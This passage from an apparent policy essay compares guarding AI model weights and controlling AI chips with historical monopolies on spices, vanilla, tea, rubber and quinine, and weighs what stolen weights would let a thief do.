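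The Company was a private business too, but it had powers that no AI developer has. It had soldiers and warships, and it could sign treaties, execute people, and decide who traded in its islands and where their inhabitants lived. A developer can vet its staff and lock its doors, but it depends on the government to arrest a spy or stop one at the border. Its employees can resign and take what they know to a competitor. Even with its powers, the Company could not prevent disloyalty, as the Dutchman on Seram showed.

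The biggest difference between AI developers and the Company is that the developers cannot remove their rivals. The Company kept its monopoly as long as it could cut down other people's trees, and lost it where it could not reach them. Several companies, some of them Chinese, now build models of similar ability, and some publish their weights. Guarding a model can therefore delay a capable rival only for as long as the rival would need to build an equal one, which recent tests suggest is months rather than decades.

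However, a developer does not need to protect its weights for 149 years, because a model loses much of its value as better ones appear. A nutmeg tree, by contrast, was as useful to the French in 1770 as it would have been in 1621. A developer that keeps its weights safe for a year may have protected them for most of the time that they were worth stealing.

### What a year could buy

The case for delay in AI rests mainly on safety. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) identifies two dangers if AI systems that carry out AI research speed up progress. Safety measures and regulation could fall behind what the models can do ("adaptation lag"), and the models could proliferate, including by theft. Slower proliferation gives developers and governments time to establish safe practices before more competitors reach the frontier and coordination becomes harder. A stolen system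 can also keep improving in the thief's hands. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that people already need years to understand a new technology and respond to it, and that this may not speed up when AI does. It also allows that rapid progress could push governments to act sooner.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations* points to the time between when a developer tells the government about a dangerous capability and when hostile groups get it. Suppose a new model can find ways to break into the software that runs power grids. Its developer tells the government after *s* months, utilities then need *D* months to fix the software, and a hostile group gets an equally good model *T* months after the developer did. The grid is exposed for *s* + *D* − *T* months, or not at all if that is zero or less. If *s* is 3, *D* is 24 and *T* is 12, the grid is exposed for 15 months. Another year of containment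 would cut that to three months. Telling the government immediately would shorten the exposure by three months without any extra security.

This argument is strongest where defenders can finish their work in a few years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that they can. Much of the software in critical infrastructure goes unpatched for years or decades because the system cannot be switched off, the supplier has gone out of business or other equipment depends on the old version. Cures for engineered diseases may also take far longer to develop than the diseases themselves. The paper therefore argues for restricting AI capabilities that favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe, while letting those that favour defenders spread widely. But these problems also weaken the case for a short delay, since cutting the exposure from ten years to nine would do little to stop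 a group that would attack within weeks of obtaining a model.

Defenders also need a way to use the time that containment gives them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes using AI to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, for example by patching infrastructure quickly, improving intrusion detection and monitoring wastewater for signs of new epidemics. Utilities and health agencies can do this only if they have access to capable models before attackers do, so a government would gain very little by withholding a model from both for the same length of time.

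The Dutch profited from every year their monopoly lasted, because they sold another crop at monopoly prices. A year in which nobody else has a dangerous model makes people safer only if somebody uses it to prepare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists measures already in use or under development, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and planning the response to cyberattacks, but it describes such efforts as uneven and largely untested. The time is still worth having, since governments that have done too little could do more, but the case for making large sacrifices to gain it depends on their doing so.

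### The price of holding on

An obvious objection to the spice precedent is that the Company kept its monopoly for so long through mass killing and the ruin of whole societies. Mostert argues that warships and military drill alone do not explain its success. The Company gained control by destroying trees and food, breaking up communities and resettling people where it could watch them from its forts. A gentler version of this policy probably could not have kept cloves off so many islands.

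Defenders of containment can reply that guarding a data centre requires nothing like this, because nobody else's living depends on the weights and there are no wild copies to find and destroy. That answers the objection for theft, but not for a government that wants only its own companies to have a capability. Such a government would also have to stop foreign companies from building it, which is much closer to cutting down other people's trees. Supporters can argue that containment buys time without endorsing such a policy, but they need to say where they would stop.

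The Company's restrictions also damaged trade. Artus Gijsels, formerly second-in-command on Ambon, wrote in 1620 that rice had cost 20 reals or less a last (about 1,250 kilograms) when he arrived. After the Company drove away the Asian traders, it charged 50 or 60. Two centuries later, according to *Amboyna*, no more than a tenth of the island was cultivated, and its people were in debt to the officials who sold them cloth. Wallace nonetheless defended the nutmeg monopoly. He thought it was a fair way to fund colonial government, provided the product was a luxury that local people could live without. His test overlooks the growers in Maluku, who could do without eating cloves but had lived by selling them.

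Advanced AI would be unlikely to pass even Wallace's test if hospitals and ministries in other countries came to rely on it. Allied governments were among the customers cut off when Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models in June 2026. Maatsuyker's warning about prices applies to these customers too, because those who cannot count on a supply have a reason to find or develop another. That may shorten the delay the holder hoped to gain. In the 1630s the Company responded to its competitors by making cloves cheap. An AI company can also cut its prices, which may discourage some customers from building their own models, but a government that fears being cut off will still want weights it can run itself.

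## Rubber, tea, vanilla and the view that possession is not capability

A government that wants to run stolen weights itself also needs chips, software that can run the model on them, engineers who understand both, and the means to keep training the model. Some people think these make up most of a developer's advantage, so a thief who takes only the weights gets the smaller part of it.

The thief still has to supply absorptive capacity, a term that the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal brought into wide use in 1990. They argued that a firm can exploit other people's discoveries only if it already has related knowledge, much of which it gains by doing its own research. Banerjee's scepticism about several motives for stealing weights comes close to this view, but the plant histories support it more strongly. Takers held vanilla, tea and rubber for decades before the plants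 produced much, and they lacked something different each time.

### Vanilla

The vanilla vine is an orchid from Mexico and Central America, and the spice comes from its cured seed pods. Around 1820 French ships brought cuttings to Réunion, an island in the Indian Ocean then called Bourbon. The vines grew and flowered there but hardly ever set pods. Inside a vanilla flower, a small flap separates the pollen from the stigma, the surface that must receive it. Insects in Mexico can get past the flap, but Réunion had no insect that could. Each flower opens for only a few hours on a single day.

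Charles Morren obtained vanilla pods in a hothouse in Liège in 1836 by pollinating the flowers by hand, and a gardener in Paris did the same soon afterwards, but neither method had any effect on Réunion. In 1841 Edmond Albius, an enslaved boy of twelve, found that he could lift the flap between the pollen and the stigma with a thin stick and press the two together with his thumb. The movement takes a few seconds. Other planters had him teach it to their workers, and by the end of the century Réunion was producing more vanilla than Mexico. Albius gained his freedom in 1848, when France abolished slavery, and died poor in 1880.

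For twenty years, then, the French had the plant and got almost nothing from it. They lacked a trick for pollinating it by hand, which anyone could learn in minutes. Mexico's growers could not have protected the trick as a secret, because insects pollinated their plants and they had no need to know it. Know-how of this kind can hold a taker back completely until one person works it out, and then it stops being a barrier. Some of what AI developers know is probably like this, such as a training method that a departing engineer could explain in a short conversation.

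### Tea

Making tea from a tea bush took a trained workforce. In 1848 the East India Company sent Robert Fortune to China to collect plants and seeds from the best districts, which were closed to foreigners. He shaved his head, wore Chinese clothes and posed as a traveller from a distant province. He also confirmed that green and black tea come from the same species, which many Europeans had doubted, and that they differ in how the leaf is processed.

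Fortune shipped his plants in Wardian cases, the sealed glass boxes that also carried cinchona and rubber. Nathaniel Ward, a London doctor, invented them after he noticed around 1830 that a fern had sprouted in a closed bottle and was living without care. Water that evaporates from the soil and leaves condenses on the glass and runs back down, so the plants need no watering. They get daylight on deck, and the glass keeps out the salt spray that killed most plants at sea. In 1833 Ward sent two cases of ferns and grasses to Sydney, and they arrived in good condition after several months. The cases did not protect plants from heat or careless handling, and many of Fortune's first tea plants died on the way. He then sowed tea seeds in the soil of the cases so that they sprouted during the voyage. In all he sent about 20,000 plants to India.

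Fortune also hired six experienced tea makers and two men who made the lead linings for tea chests, and took them to India with their tools. The Company had paid for plants, but he understood that its plantations would need people who knew how to pick, wither, roll and fire the leaf.

The Indian tea industry was under way before Fortune's work for the Company, though popular accounts often credit him with founding it. Tea grew wild in Assam, in the north-east, where local people drank it long before British officials took notice. In the 1830s the Company accepted that the Assam plant was real tea but still imported Chinese seed, which it thought superior. London merchants bought the first Assam tea at auction in 1839, nine years before Fortune set out for the Company. Planters came to regret bringing in the Chinese plant, which did badly in Assam's hot, wet lowlands and crossed with the native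 one. They eventually settled on the Assam plant, which has larger leaves and gives a heavier crop. Fortune's plants went mainly to the cooler Himalayan foothills, and the Chinese variety still does well in Darjeeling.

By the late 1880s Britain was buying more tea from India than from China. Indian planters had large estates, indentured labourers and, from the 1870s, machines to roll and dry the leaf, which Chinese producers did by hand. The skills they took from China mattered, but most of the industry did not need Chinese plants because a better one grew nearby. China could therefore have lost the British market even if it had kept every seed. Tea supports the view that possession is not capability, but it should also worry anyone who hopes to keep a monopoly, because a rival with land, labour, money and some expertise may not need to steal anything.

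### Wickham's seeds

Rubber is the best-known case and has the longest gap between taking a plant and profiting from it. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *The seeds of discord*, the British rubber manufacturer Thomas Hancock complained in 1850 that Brazilian supplies and prices were unreliable, and the director of Kew Gardens offered to help anyone who would move the tree to British territory. The government showed little interest until the 1870s, when its officials in India asked for rubber. An early batch of seed produced a dozen seedlings at Kew in 1873, but they died in India.

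Henry Wickham was an English traveller who had settled near Santarém, on the lower Amazon, after failing to get rich elsewhere. He had learned to tap rubber on the Orinoco, and his drawings of the tree's leaves helped convince the India Office that he could find the right species. In 1876 he and local workers collected about 70,000 seeds from groves near the Tapajós river, with the permission of the people who ran the groves. AgWeb's *Seed Wars* puts the weight of the load, including baskets and banana leaves, at nearly one and a half tons. Rubber seeds are oily and soon die, so speed mattered more than concealment. Wickham's ship docked at Liverpool on 10 June, and the seeds were in Kew's hothouses within days.

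About 2,700 of the seeds germinated, less than 4%. In August Kew sent 1,919 seedlings to Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, in thirty-eight Wardian cases. Twenty-two young trees reached Singapore in 1877, and seed from their descendants spread through Malaya.

Brazil had no law against exporting rubber seeds, but Wickham needed an export licence. He got it in Belém by misleadingly describing his cargo as "exceedingly delicate botanical specimens" for the royal gardens at Kew, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Bio-Pirate! Henry Wickham’s Audacious Brazilian Rubber Removal* (2013). Brazilian officials generally used such terms for dead plants and animals, so they had little reason to suspect live seed for planting. He also had help from the British consul and a local baron. The historian Warren Dean, quoted in Pesquisa FAPESP, thought the British had behaved as though Brazil had no government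 in the region.

The more dramatic parts of the story come from Wickham. In 1908, when other people were getting rich from plantation rubber, he was claiming credit for having stolen the seeds, and he later added that gunboats had chased him. He would have had little reason to flee, since he had a licence and had spent months collecting openly. Britain knighted him in 1920.

### Thirty-seven years to overtake the forest

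The trees in Ceylon first flowered in 1881, and tapping experiments began soon after. In 1890 the colony had about fifty hectares of rubber. Nobody yet knew how to take latex from a plantation tree regularly without ruining it. Tappers in the Amazon cut into the trunk with a small axe, which often damaged the growing layer beneath the bark.

Henry Ridley became director of the botanic gardens in Singapore in 1888 and spent years experimenting on the rubber trees there. He found that a tapper could reopen an old cut by shaving a thin strip of bark from its edge, and that the tree then gave more latex than it had at first. By 1895 he had developed the herringbone pattern, in which shallow sloping cuts feed a central channel. The bark had time to grow back, so a planter could tap the same tree for decades.

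Planters in Malaya were growing coffee and were not interested in rubber. They called Henry Ridley, who promoted it, "Mad Ridley". In 1894 the colony abolished his post because it cost more than it earned, and he kept working there only because the director of Kew objected. In the late 1890s Tan Chay Yan, a Chinese landowner, became the first in Malaya to succeed with a sizeable rubber plantation, of forty acres, and others began to follow.

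Rubber had a modest market until people began buying bicycles and then cars, which needed tyres. The economist Aldo Musacchio, also quoted by Pesquisa FAPESP, attributes the slow start to a shortage of capital and to traders who took no interest until the car industry grew. In 1900 Asian plantations produced four tons of rubber, while the Brazilian forest produced 27,000. Ceylon's rubber plantations grew from about 400 hectares then to 180,000 by 1923. Rubber trees take six to eight years to be ready for tapping, so much of what growers planted early in the car boom came into production around 1912. By that year, according to Oxford University Herbaria, plantation rubber was cheaper than rubber from the Amazon. Plantation output passed wild output in about 1913, and by 1916 the British plantations could meet 95 per cent of world demand for high-quality rubber.

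Plantation rubber overtook wild rubber thirty-seven years after Wickham's voyage, and the trees' growth accounts for at most eight of those years. The rest went on finding a way to tap the trees, persuading planters, raising money, bringing in labourers from India and China, and waiting for a market. This is the strongest historical evidence that having the seed is the smaller part of being able to produce the crop. Britain had the seed from 1876, as well as colonies in the right climate and the world's best network of botanic gardens, but in 1900 it was still producing almost no rubber.

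But for most of that time hardly anyone was trying to produce rubber. Manufacturers could get what they needed from the forest, and a planter who believed Ridley in 1890 would have had to compete with wild rubber in a small market. Once people wanted plantation rubber, the industry took about twelve years to go from producing four tons to undercutting the Amazon, and the trees needed more than half of that time to grow. The long delay therefore reflects a lack of interest as much as a lack of ability, and a government that stole a frontier model today would already want to use it.

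### Why Brazil could not copy the copy

Brazil still had the original trees, and its producers could in principle have responded with their own plantations. Pesquisa FAPESP gives two explanations of why they did not. The economist Zephyr Frank argues that waiting was sensible because tapping the forest was still profitable. Plantations needed capital and workers that the country could not easily mobilise, partly because coffee was a better investment, and no one could tell what rubber would be worth when the trees matured. The historian Rosineide Bentes argues that producers also knew the trees better than their critics did and expected pests to destroy trees planted close together.

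They were right about the pests. South American leaf blight, a fungus native to the Amazon, attacks the young leaves of rubber trees. It spreads slowly in the forest, where the trees stand far apart among other species, but in a plantation, where their crowns touch, it can strip the leaves from a whole field repeatedly until the trees weaken and die. Wickham left the fungus behind because he carried only seeds, and the seedlings grown from them at Kew had never been near an infected tree. The Asian plantations have stayed free of the blight.

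Henry Ford showed that money could not solve the problem. In 1927 his company acquired about 10,000 square kilometres on the Tapajós, fairly close to where Wickham had gathered his seeds, to grow rubber for its own tyres. It built an American-style town called Fordlandia, cleared the forest and planted the trees in rows. In the 1930s, as the crowns of the trees began to meet, the blight spread. The company moved most of its effort downriver to Belterra and brought in high-yielding trees from Asia. Their ancestors had spent half a century away from the fungus, and the imported trees had little resistance to it. In 1945 Ford sold both estates to the Brazilian government for about $250,000, after spending some $20 million.

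Blight is a stronger explanation than lack of capital, because Ford had the capital and failed anyway. It also complicates the idea that the original holder has a lasting advantage in using what it owns. Britain's planters were new to rubber, but they had land without the disease, which Brazil could not get. Someone who steals a model could likewise have something the developer lacks, such as spare electricity for data centres.

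### What it takes to run a very large model

Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July 2026, is a good guide to what a thief would need to run a stolen model. Engineers at several organisations have described in detail how they got it running. A closed model of similar size would need roughly the same hardware, but the thief would have less help.

The first requirement is enough memory. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that much of it is divided into separate blocks, called experts, and it uses only a few of them at a time. Most layers have 896 experts, and the model uses 16 of them for each token. It uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers in the weights file) on any one token, but the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in the chips' fast memory. AMD (2026) calculated that on a server with eight of its MI355X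 chips, each chip uses about 191 of its 288 gigabytes for weights and another 14 for a single user with a million-token conversation.

Nvidia's newest eight-chip server is the other option. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, a free program for serving language models, reports that K3 barely fits on one of these servers with B300 chips. It needs at least sixteen of the earlier B200 chips, or two servers of the size Notebookcheck gave as an example. On sixteen B300s, a single user got 118 tokens a second. This rose to 370 when a small extra model guessed the next few tokens and K3 checked them all at once.

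K3 also runs on older chips, but slowly. A user's report on Moonshot AI's download page describes running it on two servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each. One person using it alone got 16.8 tokens a second. When 54 people used it at once, the servers produced about 147 tokens a second in total, or 2.7 per person. That is roughly two words a second, which is slower than most people read.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what a ministry would need. At 147 tokens a second, the two servers produce about 12.7 million tokens a day. If 10,000 officials each ask for twenty answers a day, and an answer takes 2,000 tokens including the model's reasoning, they need 400 million tokens a day. That would take 32 pairs of servers, or about 500 chips, even if demand were perfectly level around the clock. Better chips and software would cut this number a great deal. *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0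 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), from LMSYS, the research group behind SGLang, another free serving program, reports 2,633 tokens a second per chip, against about nine in the H200 report. The real difference is smaller, because the higher figure probably counts the tokens that the model reads as well as those it writes, and reading takes much less computation. Northflank, a cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serious use and has published no official minimum.

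### Software, engineers and further training

K3 also needed new software. Most programs that serve language models store a record of each conversation that only grows, so they can keep one copy of a common opening and share it among many users. In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 instead keeps a fixed-size summary and overwrites it with every token. A program cannot simply share a summary that keeps changing, or return to an earlier version of it. The SGLang team had to rebuild how its program stores, shares and schedules this memory, and the vLLM team had to do similar work.

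Some mistakes were hard to see. An early version of SGLang calculated one value with a slightly different formula from the one used elsewhere, so the model's internal state gradually drifted while its answers still looked correct. The team found and fixed the error, but a thief with no reference copy to compare against might run a slightly broken model for a long time without noticing. Improving the speed was also slow work. The first working version produced 44 tokens a second for one user, and it took fifteen rounds of optimisation to reach 112.

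Both teams had the developer's help. LMSYS worked with Moonshot and Nvidia before the release, and Moonshot published part of the code that vLLM uses. Even then, vLLM took up so much more memory than it should have that the person with the H200 servers could not get it to work and switched to SGLang. Someone who stole a closed model without its code would have no such help and might have to work out an unusual design from the weights alone.

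A stolen model falls behind unless its new owner can train it further. In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it made from K3 by using large-scale reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) across hundreds of fields and changing some of the model's layers. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site IT Home, compares the two on Agent Arena, a ranking that draws on how real users' tasks turn out. K3 scored 0.9 per cent better than the average model and K3.1 Pro 5.1 per cent better. Moonshot could improve K3 because it had the staff, data and methods that had produced it. A thief who had stolen K3 in July and could not do this kind of training would have had an outdated model within three months.

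Simple further training is much easier. LMSYS used its own free software to train K3 on mathematics problems, adjusting only a small set of added numbers instead of the model's own 2.8 trillion. In twelve hours the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 43 to 77 per cent. The competition has only thirty problems, and models of K3's ability usually do well on it when they can reason at length, so the run is better evidence of how easily outsiders can train the model than of how much they can improve it.

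### Is this anything like a plantation industry?

One objection is that a thief can get all of this far more easily than Britain could build a rubber industry, because no stage has to take years. vLLM and SGLang could both run K3 on the day Moonshot published it, and the H200 servers were ready thirteen minutes after they started loading it. Hyperstack, a cloud company that sells the service, has run K3 on rented chips for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. Most hobbyists couldn't afford that, but a government or a large criminal group easily could.

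Much of this work also helps people who later run other models. Ridley's tapping method was useful only for rubber, but the changes that vLLM's engineers made for K3 now work for any model with a similar kind of memory, so a thief who stole such a model would have less to do. Like the Wardian case, free serving software was developed for other reasons and anyone can use it. *Kimi K3*, the documentation Moonshot AI published with the weights, lists writing compilers and speeding up GPU programs among the tasks K3 can do. A thief who got a stolen model running slowly could also have it work on making itself faster.

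China, the country American officials worry about most, is also the rival best able to use a stolen model. Britain had no rubber planters in 1876, but China already has companies that design, train and serve models of this size. Moonshot ran some of its tests on H20 chips, a less powerful design that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. The view that possession is not capability is more reassuring about small states and criminal groups, which would find it harder both to steal a frontier model and to use it.

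Defenders of the view can fairly reply that running a model is very different from using it on a large scale. One copy on rented chips can answer questions for a few dozen people. Banerjee's more worrying scenario, in which a lagging country uses a stolen model to make its AI research several times faster, would need thousands of copies running at once, with enough chips left over for the experiments they propose. For scale, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter. Over a year, that is about 70,000 times the cost of Hyperstack's setup. Anthropic's figure covers training and service to millions of customers, which a thief could do without, but a research programme on even a hundredth of that budget would be hard to assemble quickly.

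How much capability stolen weights give a thief therefore depends on what the thief wants to do. A group that wants help planning one cyberattack or designing one weapon needs only a single working copy and some patience, so the weights are nearly all it needs. Running a government ministry on the model takes hundreds of older chips and a competent engineering team, which many governments could manage within a year. Overtaking the leading developers takes about as many chips as they have, and only a few companies can make those chips.

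## Quinine cartels, rubber quotas and the view that control belongs at a bottleneck

A government that doubts it can keep model weights secret could control the chips a thief would need to run them. Unlike weights, AI chips are physical objects, and a handful of companies make them in factories that cost billions of dollars. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so buyers have to keep replacing them. A customs service that misses one shipment can therefore still stop the next, whereas a developer can't undo the theft of its weights.

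Some people argue that control belongs at a bottleneck, a stage of production that every user depends on and few suppliers can provide. Their best example is cinchona in the decades after it left the Andes. The Dutch never had the plant to themselves, because British India had Mamani's seed too. Yet for about twenty years a Dutch-run cartel controlled the price of quinine across most of the world.

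### How the Dutch took over quinine

Java had 97 per cent of the world's cinchona by around 1930, and its lead began with better trees. Chemists tested the bark, and planters raised new trees from those richest in quinine. Ledger's variety grew poorly on many soils, so planters grafted its shoots onto the roots of the hardier red-bark tree, the species Spruce had collected in Ecuador.

But growing the bark did not give the Dutch control of the medicine. German companies had dominated quinine manufacture since the 1870s (Roersch Van Der Hoogte, 2015, *Colonial Agro-Industrialism*). They also had a say in the Kina Bureau, an Amsterdam body founded in 1913 that linked growers and manufacturers (*kina* is Dutch for cinchona). The First World War cut the German companies off from Java's bark. They lost their place in the Bureau, and Dutch factories took over their export markets. A new agreement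 in 1918 left the Bureau in Dutch hands.

By 1923 it covered 122 estates and three Dutch quinine manufacturers, one in Java and two in the Netherlands. The growers had been supplying a fixed amount of bark each year, but when demand for quinine stagnated, the manufacturers persuaded them to supply only as much as quinine sales required. The Bureau now set quotas and prices for bark and quinine.

The Bureau also controlled the quinine test on which bark prices depended. Until 1920, many laboratories tested bark, using different methods. The Bureau had six Dutch professors devise a standard method and opened its own laboratory in Amsterdam, which later tested most of Java's bark.

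Foreign manufacturers could join an international cartel but had no seat in the Bureau. Emil Barell, a director of the Swiss company Roche, explained in 1927 that a manufacturer who heard that the Bulgarian government wanted 100 kilos of a quinine salt had to ask Amsterdam for permission to offer a special price. Very often, he said, the Bureau refused and gave the sale to the Dutch group. The British manufacturer Howards wanted to turn the cartel "from an Autocracy into a Republic", but the German members kept quiet because they feared worse treatment.

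Two companies tried to get around the cartel by buying from the few Java growers who had stayed outside it. The Japanese company Hoshi signed up two growers in 1917, and Roche signed up three in 1923. The Bureau dealt with both companies by letting them into the international cartel. Roche received a large production quota and kept its private contracts until 1928, and Hoshi joined in 1926. The Dutch could make these concessions because newcomers needed bark and nearly all of it came from Java, so there were never many outsiders to win over.

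### Blocking useful knowledge

A government research station in the mountains south of Bandung had done much to make Java's cinchona competitive. By 1932 growers had more bark than they could sell, and the station's director, Mathieu Kerbosch, advised the colonial administration against improving methods to the point of raising yields per hectare. The station was already short of money because the Bureau had taken away most of its income from testing bark and the colonial government had stopped funding it. By 1937 only five of its nine full-time scientists still worked on cinchona.

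In the mid-1930s the Bureau stopped scientists from publishing their research on cinchona in Java, mainly because it feared new plantations in the Belgian Congo. By then, the Congo's research station was already growing high-quality seed from the Dutch government's own estate. Roersch Van Der Hoogte attributes the transfer to negotiations by Prince Leopold of Belgium, though another account calls the seed a gift from Princess Juliana of the Netherlands. The chemical engineer who ran the station had spent several years studying plantations in Java. Congo's output rose from 200 tons in 1943 to more than 900 in 1948, giving German manufacturers a source of good bark other than the Dutch.

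Roersch Van Der Hoogte argues that the secrecy also damaged the Dutch industry, because it weakened the research that had given Java its lead. The cartel harmed patients too. The Indian pharmacologist R. N. Chopra wrote in 1942 that the Bureau had matched the area planted with cinchona to "what the world can afford to buy and not what it really needs".

### War and the synthetic drugs

The cartel depended on trees in one colony and factories in two countries, and it lost them all within two years. Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940 and made the Dutch manufacturers hand over their stocks to German companies. Japan occupied Java in 1942. Allied armies were about to fight in some of the most malarial places in the world, and the enemy controlled their main source of quinine. The United States sent teams back to the Andes to look for wild bark, but its troops relied mostly on mepacrine,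 a synthetic drug that its German inventors sold as Atebrin.

Germany ran short of quinine during the First World War, and its chemists afterwards looked for substitutes. The chemical company I.G. Farben brought out plasmoquine in the 1920s and Atebrin in the early 1930s. The Kina Bureau responded with publicity. A 1933 pamphlet quoted the League of Nations' malaria experts, who thought the synthetic drugs were still experimental, and in 1937 the cartel's members spent almost 750,000 guilders on promoting quinine.

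The experts had good reason to be cautious, because the new drugs had unpleasant side effects. Armies used them anyway once they could not get quinine. After the war, chloroquine, another German discovery, proved safer and replaced quinine for most patients.

The Bureau tried to restore its old position after 1945. It reached an agreement with the Congolese planters in 1951, but they exceeded their quotas and sold bark outside the agreement, which had collapsed by 1955. Indonesia, independent since 1949, wanted to control its own bark. In December 1957 Indonesian workers, students and soldiers began seizing Dutch businesses, and by the following summer the government controlled the country's cinchona.

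### The Stevenson Plan

Britain tried something similar with rubber in 1922 and gave up after six years. Its planters in Malaya and Ceylon were the world's largest producers, but a recession and longer-lasting tyres had left them with more rubber than they could sell. Cars now needed three new tyres a year instead of about five, according to *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods*, a British study from the end of the 1920s. The growers asked the government to limit exports. Wueschner notes in *Herbert Hoover, Great Britain, and the Rubber Crisis, 1923-1926* that the industry was less desperate than it claimed, since 46 of the 51 companies that supplied figures paid dividends in 1922. A committee under James Stevenson, a government adviser, at first opposed limits because the Dutch would not take part. It recommended them anyway in October 1922, and the limits took effect on 1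 November.

Local committees assessed each estate's "standard production", the amount it could produce with moderate tapping. The estate could export a set percentage of this amount at a low rate of duty. If it exported more, the duty on all its exports rose, eventually to a prohibitive level. The percentage started at 60 and changed every quarter based on the previous quarter's average London price. The target price was one shilling and three pence a pound, which gave growers a moderate profit.

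| Average London price per pound | Effect on the next quarter's limit |
|---|---|
| 1s 6d or more | Up 10 percentage points |
| 1s 3d to 1s 6d | Up 5 points |
| 1s to 1s 3d | Down 5 points, but not below 60 |
| Less than 1s | Down to 55, then 5 points lower each quarter until the price recovered |

An estate assessed at 100 tons a quarter could therefore export 60 tons at first. If the price averaged 1s 4d, it could export 65 tons the next quarter, and if the price then rose to 1s 7d, it could export 75.

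The rules adjusted the limit slowly, and only in response to past prices. In 1924 American tyre makers, who resented the scheme, bought as little rubber as they could. The price fell below a shilling, and by the end of the year the limit was down to 50 per cent. In 1925 drivers began using a new low-pressure tyre that needed about two pounds more rubber than the old one. The price rose from 1s 6d in January to 4s 8d in June. In New York it averaged 72.5 cents a pound that year, against 26.1 cents in 1924. The limit could rise by no more than ten points a quarter, so going from 50 to 100 per cent took at least five quarters. It reached 100 in February 1926, when the shortage was nearly over.

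By then manufacturers had bought rubber far in advance at around four shillings, and they responded by using less. They made tyres with reclaimed rubber and learned to make low-pressure ones that needed no more rubber than the old type. By June 1926 the price had fallen to 1s 9d, the same figure to which the British government had just raised its target. An MP pointed out that the scheme had begun with a target of 1s 3d, when estates could produce rubber for about 10d. Leo Amery, the Colonial Secretary, replied that the change brought the scheme more into line with conditions in the industry, according to Hansard (1926), the record of Parliament. The scheme had begun as a rescue for growers who were selling at a loss, and it now aimed for a price about twice their costs.

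### Who gained from the quotas

The Dutch government stayed out of the scheme. British-owned estates in the Dutch East Indies, which grew 25 to 30 per cent of the colony's rubber, agreed to follow the limits. Other growers there could sell as much as they liked at the higher price. According to Hansard, Amery accepted in May 1927 that stable prices helped producers outside the scheme, but he saw no reason to expect long-term harm to British interests.

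Many of these producers were small farmers in Sumatra and Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. Purwanto explains in *The Economy of Indonesian Smallholder Rubber, 1890s-1940* that they learned to grow rubber by working on plantations, some of them in Malaya, and brought seeds home. They needed little capital, because they planted the trees on old rice land or beside other crops and tapped them with family labour. Unlike an estate with a payroll and shareholders, they could wait out low prices by living off their other crops. Local officials had little success in persuading them to grow food. Exports from Jambi, a district of Sumatra, grew from 4,300 tons in 1919 to more than 20,000 in 1929.

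The quotas did more damage after they ended. High prices had led farmers in the Dutch colony to plant heavily from 1925 to 1927. The trees needed years to mature, so much of their rubber reached the market in the early 1930s, during the Depression.

The United States, which used about three quarters of the rubber from Asia, also looked for other suppliers. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, asked Congress for $500,000 to investigate new growing areas and supported research on synthetic rubber. The tyre maker Harvey Firestone leased a million acres in Liberia for ninety-nine years, and Ford began a plantation on the Tapajós that later failed. American newspapers credited Hoover with the fall in prices in 1926, but Wueschner doubts that he had much to do with it. The economists Frank and Musacchio attribute the fall to competition from Dutch plantations and others.

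The British Empire's share of world rubber production fell from 67 per cent in 1922 to 57 per cent while the scheme was running, according to Time's *Global Rubber War*. Britain lifted the limits on 1 November 1928, and the London price fell that month to about eight and a half pence. By March 1932 it was under two pence, and Dutch planters were ready to cooperate. But The Spectator (1932) reported that the Dutch planters faced a large and growing number of local planters. In 1934 the British, Dutch and French empires formed a single cartel, which also banned the export of planting material.

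None of this produced a synthetic substitute on a large scale, and in 1941 American factories still made only about 8,000 tons of synthetic rubber. Then Japan conquered Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, and the American government paid for a new industry that made more than 700,000 tons in 1944. Chemists already knew how to make usable synthetic rubber, but few companies had reason to make it on that scale while plantation rubber was on sale, even at high prices.

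### Why one cartel lasted longer

A simple formula shows why the Dutch did better with quinine than the British did with rubber. Suppose a cartel has a share *s* of the market. When the price rises by 1 per cent, customers buy *d* per cent less and producers outside the cartel sell *f* per cent more. The cartel then has to cut its own sales by *E* per cent for each 1 per cent increase in price:

*E* = (*d* + (1 − *s*) × *f*) / *s*

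If *E* is greater than 1, the cartel loses more income from the sales it gives up than it gains from the higher price.

Suppose *d* is 0.3, because customers have few alternatives, and *f* is 0.5, because outsiders can at first do little more than tap or strip their existing trees harder. To raise the price by 10 per cent, a cartel with Java's 97 per cent of the market has to cut its sales by about 3 per cent. One with the British Empire's 67 per cent of the rubber market has to cut by about 7 per cent. Revenue rises for both. Now suppose outsiders have had time to plant, and *f* rises to 2. The quinine cartel's cut is still under 4 per cent, but the rubber cartel's is over 14 per cent, and its revenue falls by about 6 per cent. The values of *d* and *f* are only illustrative, but a smaller share requires a larger cut whatever they are.

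A good substitute raises *d*, and no market share can make up for that. If *d* were 1.5, even a cartel with 97 per cent of the market would lose money by raising its price. The quinine cartel worked because it had few rivals and no serious substitute, and because it could reach agreements with the outsiders who appeared. The British had only the first of these advantages, and only for a while, because they could not negotiate with tens of thousands of Sumatran farmers.

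### Controls on AI chips

The supply of AI chips is even more concentrated than the supply of quinine was. Nvidia, in the United States, designs most of the advanced ones, TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. It has also worked with the Netherlands and Japan to limit sales of chipmaking machines.

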